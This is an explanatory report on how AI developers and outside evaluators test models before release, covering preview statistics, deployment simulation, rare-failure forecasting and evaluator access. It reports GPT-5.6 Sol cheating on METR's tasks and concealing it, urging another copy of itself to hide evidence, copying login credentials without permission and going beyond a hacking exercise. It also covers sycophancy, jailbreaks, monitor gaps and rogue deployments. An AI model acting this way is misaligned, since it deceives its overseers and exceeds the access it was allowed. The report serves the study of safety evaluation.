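After n conversations without the failure, the developer wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

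(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a developer that observes 300 conversations without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 conversations without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, traces such bounds back to 1934 and cites work from 1993 on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small failure rate.

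Suppose twenty partners, about as many as OpenAI had for GPT-5.6, each hold 5,000 conversations a day for 13 days. That makes 1.3 million conversations and an upper bound of 2.3 failures per million. If customers then hold 10 billion conversations a week, a failure at that rate would happen about 23,000 times a week. The preview can't rule that out, although the true number may be zero.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) acknowledges that multiplying a failure rate by a volume like this is only a first approximation, because it leaves out attackers who adapt to the model. The result also depends on whether "failure" means only harmful answers or includes all missed refusals and garbled replies.

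Whether 23,000 failures a week would be tolerable depends on what they are. A developer might accept that many rude replies, but not that many working instructions for a nerve agent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses this kind of judgement to calculate how many tests are needed. In its example, a regulator considers an unsafe launch a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model would fail 1% of tests, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the regulator needs 9,204, and at 0.01%, 92,097.

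These numbers are about three times what the rule of three requires. One reason is that the regulator wants stronger evidence than 95% confidence. The figures also fit a calculation that assumes even an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

Any change to the model or its filters during a preview reduces n, because earlier conversations tested a different system. If the developer in the example makes its last change three days before the preview ends, only 300,000 conversations count towards the version it will sell. The bound then rises to 10 per million, or 100,000 failures a week.

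### Similar use within each partner

Real conversations are not independent. A law firm may use a model to summarise contracts all day, through the same software and with the same system instructions. If the first thousand summaries contain no failure of a certain kind, the next thousand probably won't either, so they add little information.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview many people from a few villages. They correct for it by calculating an effective sample size:

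n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of conversations per partner, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike two conversations from the same partner are than two from different partners. At ρ = 0 they are no more alike, and all 1.3 million conversations count as separate observations. At ρ = 1 every conversation with a given partner turns out the same way, so 20 partners provide only 20 observations.

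Even when ρ is only 0.01, a developer with 65,000 conversations per partner has to divide the total number of conversations by about 651, which leaves an effective sample of about 2,000. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

| Assumed ρ | Effective number of conversations | Upper bound, failures per million | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300,000 | 2.3 | 23,000 |
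| 0.0001 | 173,000 | 17 | 170,000 |
| 0.001 | 19,700 | 150 | 1.5 million |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 15 million |
| 0.1 | 200 | 15,000 | 150 million |

Statisticians developed this correction for averages, so it is only a rough guide when there are no failures at all, but a concrete case gives nearly the same answer. Suppose one customer in seven connects the model to a certain kind of database, and a fault appears in 1% of those customers' conversations and in no one else's. That corresponds to a ρ of slightly under 0.01 and an overall failure rate of 0.14%. The chance that none of the 20 partners uses such a database is (6/7)²⁰, or nearly 5%, and in that case the preview will miss the fault however many conversations the partners have.

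A developer therefore learns much more from adding partners than from more use by each partner. With ρ at 0.01, cutting each partner from 65,000 conversations to 1,000 would reduce the effective sample only from about 2,000 to 1,820. Spreading the original 1.3 million conversations over 200 partners would raise it to 19,700. By this measure, the nearly 200 partners who tried GPT-5.5 could have told OpenAI about ten times as much about rare failures as the 20 or so who tried GPT-5.6, if both groups were equally varied.

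Nobody can measure ρ for a failure that has never occurred. A developer can measure it for something common, such as requests that a filter blocks, and assume that rarer problems cluster to the same degree. But rare failures may cluster more, because they often depend on a combination of tools and data that only a few customers have.

Even 2,000 effective conversations are enough to measure common problems. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, a sample of that size can estimate the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether the filter needs work. This was one of the things OpenAI hoped to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview. By the regulator's standard above, the same sample could also show that a model fails in fewer than 1% of conversations, but not that it fails in fewer than 0.1%.

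### Users unlike the public

Developers select partners for their importance, security or ability to give useful feedback, so partners are not the random sample of future customers that the correction for similar use still assumes.

Drug trials have a similar weakness. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, describe "volunteer bias", in which people who are unusually health-conscious, or whose earlier treatment has failed, may be more likely to join a study. Randomly assigning volunteers to a drug or a placebo keeps the comparison between the groups fair, but doesn't make the volunteers resemble other patients.

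Preview partners usually have engineers who write careful instructions and check the answers, but a member of the public may paste in an incomplete question, believe the reply and act on it. Few partners will use a model as a lonely teenager might, or ask it about a frightening symptom. A preview limited to companies can therefore go well without testing some of the situations where a bad answer would do the most harm.

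The difference is greatest for deliberate misuse. A vetted partner has signed a contract and knows the developer is monitoring its account, so it has little reason to ask for help with a crime. Suppose one in a thousand of the 1.3 million conversations contains an attempt to get past the safeguards, which gives 1,300 attempts. If all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.23% per attempt, even before any correction for similar use.

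Real attackers also refine wordings that nearly work, so their success rate rises with practice. Developers commission expert testers for this reason.

#### Long conversations with Bing

Some failures appear only in long conversations. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The preview had testers in more than 169 countries, making it far larger than the partner previews of 2026. The New York Times journalist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for over two hours and found the exchange disturbing. He acknowledged in his column that most people would probably use Bing for simpler things, such as homework and shopping.

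Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or lead to replies in a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company also said that testers were using the chatbot for social entertainment, which it had not fully foreseen.

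In a later post in the same series, Microsoft announced a limit of five exchanges per session and 50 per day for testers. About 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages. In a preview with 1,000 similar conversations, about ten would have been that long, and few of those would have involved a user determined to provoke the model. A company that used the same model only to answer search queries might have had no conversations that long.

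A developer can correct for this by calculating a separate bound for each kind of conversation. If 1% of 1.3 million conversations are long and none of them fails, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.023% for long conversations, a hundred times the overall figure. The rule gives no bound for kinds of conversation that partners never had.

### Failures that nobody reports

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that conversations like Roose's revealed things "impossible to discover in the lab" (Fortune, 2023). But Microsoft had an earlier chance to discover them. It had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020, and in 2022 that chatbot told a user she was "irrelevant and doomed". The user posted the exchange on a Microsoft forum, where another tester wrote that the bot needed to be removed or fixed completely. According to *Early testers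 reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023), the customer service representative answering questions there did not seem to know what the complaint was about.

Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, later wrote that Microsoft had received "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He then admitted that his team had missed some cases. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) describes another complaint from the forum, in which a user asked the chatbot how to give feedback about its performance and it replied, "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

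Testing an older model in India could not have shown exactly how the 2023 version would behave. It did give Microsoft a reason to try long, hostile conversations, but the people who needed that warning didn't receive it.

The rule of three can allow for this. If testers notice a failure and get a report to the right team with probability d, the bound becomes 3/(nd). If only one failure in a hundred leads to a report that the developer acts on, the bound in the example with 1.3 million independent conversations rises from 2.3 to 230 per million, or 2.3 million failures a week. Preview partners probably report more reliably than forum users because they have a contact at the developer. But they can only report failures they recognise, and a plausible error on page 40 of a long document may go unnoticed.

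#### The GPT-4o update

A small preview may also miss a failure that users like. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of ordinary ChatGPT users. This was not a partner preview, because the product was already on sale and the testers were not partners, but it is still useful evidence about what small trials can miss.

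OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an A/B test that compared users of a new version of its model with users of the old one, using ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users of the new version seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good too. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users. By Sunday 27 April it could see this was a mistake. It changed the system instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

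A larger trial would not have helped, because it would only have given OpenAI more confidence that people enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal for this update, and suspected that this had contributed to the problem. If so, the trial tested for user approval, which the model had already been partly trained to win. Ratings were similarly uninformative in Bing's first week, when 71% of those Microsoft received for the chatbot's answers were positive.

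In response, OpenAI planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when user metrics look good. It also considered adding an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which volunteers would give direct feedback before launch. This would make releasing an update more like a preview, but volunteers who enjoy compliments could mislead OpenAI again unless it asked them the right questions. The testers' vague sense that something was off was more informative than the statistics, so a developer should want partners to report such impressions even when they can't point to a failed task.

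### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has since developed a method called deployment simulation, which tests a new model on what the public has already asked an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and remove information that identifies them.
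2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not seen before.
4. Another model grades the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies serves as the forecast for the launch.
5. After the launch, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results.

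The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. They improved the method after GPT-5.4 launched, so the final forecasts were not made entirely in advance, but they settled on them before looking at the real rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The GPT-5.6 system card reports a smaller error, a factor of 1.2, but on an easier test. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the results with what that model had done. This tests how realistic the replay is, but not how well the method predicts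 the behaviour of a new model and its users. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much since making them.

#### Where the forecasts helped

Deployment simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

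For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The simulation did better on eight of the 11 rates that changed substantially. But a developer can't know beforehand which rates those will be, so the overall result is the fairer guide to how far to trust the simulation's forecasts.

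The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

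Models can recognise many safety tests and may behave better than usual when they do. The method also reduces this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for traditional tests. Models should also rarely mistake partners' everyday work in a preview for a test, but they may recognise partners' benchmarks.

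Before GPT-5.6 went on general sale, OpenAI used simulation to forecast how often Sol would produce disallowed content. It expected about the same overall rate as for GPT-5.5, with prohibited sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and unacceptable replies about mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. Twenty companies testing the model on code and documents could hardly have detected such small changes, especially on subjects that seldom come up at work.

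#### What a replay leaves out

Deployment simulation is also limited by its sample size, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Across 10 billion weekly conversations, a failure at that rate would happen 50,000 times a week even if each conversation contained only one reply.

Discovering a new kind of failure takes more data than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 replies from real GPT-5.4 traffic for new misbehaviour. The rule of three would have suggested an upper limit of about four per million on the rate of any misbehaviour they missed. They set the limit at 29 per million because they assumed that the search would reliably spot a new behaviour only after at least ten appearances, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Preview partners also need to see a new failure repeatedly to recognise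 it, because an engineer who sees one strange reply will often just try again.

The new model writes only one reply in each replayed conversation, so in a long conversation the old model's earlier replies may have kept problems from developing. A fault like Bing's, in which a chatbot gradually picks up a hostile tone, might therefore not appear. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, but such a fault could be too rare to affect their averages.

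Tools are a further difficulty, because an unreleased model that repeats an old coding task on live systems could delete real files. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult material such as the original session and a copy of the code.

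The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, API customers, Codex and conversations with attached files. Partners do much of their work in these ways, so a preview and a simulation cover largely different uses. Partners can also try tasks that customers didn't attempt with the old model because it wasn't good enough, so old conversations contain few examples of them.

Developers have the best data for this method, but outsiders can attempt it. Estimates based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's recent data.

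### Forecasting failures from near misses

Both a preview and a simulation count failures that have happened. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimate how likely a failure is before anyone has seen one. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a tester who sends the request once will almost certainly conclude that the model is safe. But if 1,000 people send it, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets the dangerous answer.

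The researchers call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred requests, look at the highest values and work out how quickly these rise as the number of requests grows. For this they convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the top 1/n of requests begins at a score that satisfies

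ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

The method fits a line with constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, uses the line to find the score for a much larger n, and converts that score back into a probability.

As an invented example, suppose the most effective of 100 requests works once in 10⁴ attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10³. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On the fitted line, it falls by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold, to 2.25 at 10,000 requests and about 1.69 at 100,000. The most effective of 100,000 requests would therefore work about once in 49 attempts, even though a test of 1,000 requests might not have produced any harmful answers.

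Jones and colleagues tested this on four models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generation, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 requests was to succeed. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ones.

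An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still be useful, since a test with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. A developer that expects the worst request to work once in 50 attempts has good reason to delay a launch, even if the true figure might be once in 500.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, but an attacker would be satisfied with any useful answer. For a more realistic test, the team sent each of 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times and checked the answers for a telltale word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the highest probability would exceed one half.

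The team also forecast how often a model would choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown when given different system instructions. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model might act differently when it isn't limited to a fixed set of answers.

The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test. But 10 billion conversations a week is nearly 8,000 times the 1.3 million in the preview, and the ratio grows with every week on sale. The result is also sensitive to which requests were sampled, because the method fits a line to ten points. Above all, the method assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, and the researchers did not study attackers who learn from their failures.

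They suggest that small beta tests could supply representative requests, which would let developers learn more from a preview. A developer could take 1,000 of its partners' requests and run each one 100 times in a sealed copy of the service. That would produce only 100,000 replies, fewer than the combined total for two partners in the example. Partners would have to agree, and the developer could not include those whose requests it must delete immediately. Any forecast based on these replies would apply only to further work of the kind the partners do.

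When failures are very rare, measuring how often they occur takes a great many runs of each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a method that needs far fewer. Researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each of the copy's answers by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the copy. The method estimates the risk of one request at a time, so somebody has to think of the dangerous request first.

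## What outside evaluators can test before launch

Partners get a new model early to use it, while evaluators test it with dangerous requests and contrived situations that a partner such as a law firm would rarely encounter. OpenAI gave its 2026 models to evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), SecureBio and METR before putting them on general sale. A partner can also act as an evaluator, as Amazon, a Glasswing partner, did when its researchers reported the jailbreak of Fable 5.

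Outsiders can also judge a developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company published. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if criminals trained it further. Few outside groups had the computing power or expertise to test this, so OpenAI ran the experiment itself, took advice from reviewers over several weeks, and changed parts of the method in response. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to invent their own biological scenarios and score how much the model would help an expert or a novice.

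### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator's result applies only to the checkpoint it tested, and checkpoints of the same model can differ widely, as those of Mythos Preview did. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The version that Glasswing's partners received in April scored about seven months ahead of the trend, while an earlier checkpoint, which some testers had used, scored close to GPT-5.5. Sceptics cited the earlier scores to argue that Anthropic was exaggerating. They were right about the earlier checkpoint, but the partners never received that version.

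Evaluators use a version with fewer safeguards to find out what an attacker could do after bypassing them. The ordinary version may refuse a task that it is able to do. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills, its experts used the launch version and switched to one with reduced refusals whenever the launch version refused. They also needed the launch version because they could test safeguards only on a model that had them.

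Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators who can read the raw reasoning may catch sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave GPT-5.5 a test that gave it an incentive to score below 50%. The model scored 99.6%, so it was not sandbagging. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of the samples, its reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. Evaluators who saw only the answers would have recorded a pass and missed this suspicion.

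Some developers give evaluators more access than others. In a study for AISI, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full reasoning of three Claude models but not of GPT-5, which makes the models harder to compare.

Internal documents and incident reports can show how a model behaved when the developer's own staff used it. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's 2025 risk report using existing internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic also gave METR (2026) an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed and suspected that the assessment had missed more.

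Evaluators also need enough time and computing power. AISI gave GPT-5.5 ten attempts at a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack once, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Its performance was still improving at that limit, so a criminal with a bigger budget might do better.

### When a test escapes its boundaries

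Deep access creates its own risks. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise with GPT-5.6 Sol and another company's models. It switched off Sol's cyber classifiers and gave the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told the models which systems were off limits, but not how they could use the open internet. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the exercise, two of them involving Sol. In one, Sol used an access token that another company's model had left exposed online and registered accounts with outside internet services. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the exercise began and contained the activity within about an hour.

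A test by the security company Irregular accidentally led one of OpenAI's models to break into a real website. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error meant that they did, and the test's fictional target had the same name as the real site.

OpenAI promised to review how it handles requests for internet access and reduced safeguards. Stricter isolation would have prevented Irregular's accident with little harm to the test. AISI faces a harder choice, because a model without internet access is less like a real attacker. Extra checks will also take up some of the time before a launch.

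### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding tool, updated answers to a risk questionnaire and information on incidents inside the company.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The test has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hired skilled people to do most of them, so it knows roughly how long each task takes a human. The model then tries every task six times, and METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate, which normally falls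 as the tasks get longer.

In a simplified version of this curve, a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h),

where h is the time horizon. A model that completes 40% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 × 0.4/0.6, or about 11 hours. If it completes 95% of them, its horizon is 16 × 0.95/0.05, or 304 hours. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as success in the longest tasks.

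GPT-5.6 Sol made this hard to decide because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
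|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

None of these options works well. The usual rule may underestimate the model, which might have completed some of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. But METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and added that the wording of tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

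METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but it is less independent than a measurement would have been because it relied partly on OpenAI's scores. The long-term trend is also little help in identifying an unusual model that departs from it.

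Sol cheated, sometimes concealed what it had done, and in one kind of incident tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

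A well-behaved model and a skilfully deceptive one could look the same to an outside evaluator, which leaves the developer with no test result that would settle which one it has. METR thinks that telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-launch evaluation does not provide.

### Who can stop publication

METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

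In 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The excerpts require testers to get written approval before publishing and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. One excerpt makes an exception for results from the generally available version. That exception would not cover a danger found only in a version without safeguards, because OpenAI never puts that version on sale. Under the same excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected as long as they remain secret.

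OpenAI has good reason to check reports for secrets, such as how to get past a safeguard. But the excerpts do not limit its grounds for refusing approval, so an evaluator has to rely on the company's goodwill. A better contract would let OpenAI remove only specified technical details and would require the evaluator to disclose that OpenAI had removed them.

METR obtained better terms for its study of how developers use AI internally, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and none had the right to approve the report. They could still redact their own non-public information or leave the study without an announcement. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

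Payment is a smaller problem than access. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of what they find, and some decline. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments or model evaluations, although companies give it free access and tokens. An evaluator that refuses money still needs the developer's permission to test the next model before launch.

### Two tests that did not settle the final version

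AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards shows why one round of testing is not enough. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that made the model produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but it gave AISI a version with a configuration error, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. GPT-5.5 went on sale without outside confirmation that OpenAI had fixed a weakness that experts had found in less than a working day. OpenAI reported that its launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from other external red-teaming campaigns, but this does not establish that it also blocked AISI's.

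METR had a limited window in March 2026 to test an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave a stronger version to Glasswing's partners on 7 April. When METR added its result to its public list on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. By then, partners had spent a month using the stronger version, which this result did not describe.

An early test is still useful because the developer has more time to act on the results. However, Epoch AI's comparison suggests the model's hacking skills improved a lot after the early checkpoint, so a reassuring early result would have needed rechecking.

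### Has testing time shrunk?

The best-known evidence that testing time has shrunk is *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, which the Financial Times published on 11 April 2025. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently been given "just days" for evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model as o3 and contrasts this with six months of testing for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

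The comparison probably makes the loss look larger than it was. GPT-4 was an early case, so its testers had to invent much of their method, while those who tested o3 could reuse earlier benchmarks. Although a few days is too short, six months would be impractical at the present pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and its successor 77 days later, so a six-month test of GPT-5.5 would have ended long after customers had moved on.

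OpenAI's 2026 system cards measure much of the testing in units other than days. The GPT-5.5 card gives AISI's six hours and the token limits for its tests, and the GPT-5.6 card gives the computing time OpenAI spent searching for jailbreaks. These figures help readers judge effort, but not whether a team had time to investigate something odd. The start date for GPT-5.6's private red teamers is more informative. They started 36 days before general release, which is much longer than the "days" of 2025 and much shorter than six months. OpenAI says safeguard testing also continued during the preview.

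The developers reply that automation makes shorter testing sufficient. This is largely right for known problems. A computer can repeat thousands of old tests overnight, and OpenAI now runs simulated deployments that would have been impossible by hand.

METR's roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to set up access, choose suitable software to put around the model and restart runs when something breaks. Software flags possible cheating, and then several people review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. This review is more work for a model that cheats as much as Sol.

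Automation is also weaker on problems that nobody has described to it. OpenAI tested this on the system that monitors GPT-5.5 for misbehaviour and rates its severity from 0 to 4. It removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, then gave the monitor examples from that category. The monitor rated 95% of the cases that belonged at level 3 as 2 or higher, but rated fewer than half of them as 3. People mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed many of these. OpenAI is adding stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

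AISI's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's long automated search. This is also hard to reconcile with the claim that automation is sufficient. Automation justifies spending less time repeating old tests, but the time it saves should go to people looking for new failures.

### What a longer preview would repair

Retesting would benefit most from a longer preview. With another week or two, OpenAI could have sent AISI a correctly configured version of GPT-5.5, and AISI could have retried its jailbreak. SecureBio also tested checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the launched version, and planned to repeat its tests on that version. It could have done this before launch if OpenAI had frozen the model earlier.

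The GPT-5.6 preview lasted thirteen days, which is about enough time for one METR evaluation if nothing goes wrong. That leaves no time for OpenAI to fix what METR finds and for METR to test again. Six weeks would probably allow both, but the extra time would be wasted if evaluators kept testing an old checkpoint while partners used a new one.

More time would help less with measuring Sol's time horizon. METR would need longer tasks that are harder to cheat on, and people to complete them first. A single 270-hour task takes one person nearly seven working weeks. Evaluators have to prepare such tasks long before a model arrives, so they need steady funding more than a long preview.

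A longer preview also would not change who can block a report, stop models from recognising tests, or reduce the risk from models that a developer's own staff already use. In its study of the four companies, METR examined their most capable internal models on a schedule independent of any launch. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months, and carried out another assessment between August and October 2026.

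## What is documented at each stage

Most people learn about evaluators' findings from the developer's system card. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, when the preview began, and another on 9 July, when the models went on general sale. The July card contains much more from outside evaluators, but neither reports any findings from partners.

### Who needs to know what

Before partners connect an unfamiliar model to their own files, they should know which version they will get, which safeguards will be on, who can see their data and which faults the developer has already found.

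The June card gave useful warnings about known faults. OpenAI described an incident in which a user inside the company asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running, but the job could not read its files in the cloud. Sol searched the computer for hidden login credentials, copied them to another machine without permission and restarted the job. A partner that read this on the first day could remove spare credentials before giving Sol access to its systems, but the warning would have been much less useful after two weeks of use.

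To judge a result they can't repeat, outside researchers need details such as the version, the settings and the number of attempts. OpenAI reports success rates of 5% for Sol and 4% for GPT-5.5 on the hard tasks in one of Irregular's hacking benchmarks. It also gives the counts, 4 of 67 and 3 of 69, so researchers can see that the models differ by only one task. Such details matter most during a preview, when an objection could still affect the launch.

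The model may already affect members of the public who can't use it yet, for example if a partner uses it to change software they rely on. They need to know what dangers the developer found and why it is restricting access. Customers at general release also need to know what has changed since the preview and, later, about updates and incidents. While waiting for the release of GPT-5.6, thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that the June card was "the best hint" about the new model.

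### The two GPT-5.6 cards compared

OpenAI promised in June to publish an updated card at general availability, and it did. Most of the text is the same.

| Part of the card | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Five main points and an explanation of the preview | A sixth point, on stricter cyber safeguards; no explanation of the preview |
| Training data | A general description | Same |
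| Disallowed content and resistance to attacks | OpenAI's own tests | Same |
| Health, factual errors and bias | OpenAI's own tests | Same |
| Alignment | OpenAI's own tests and examples of misbehaviour | Same |
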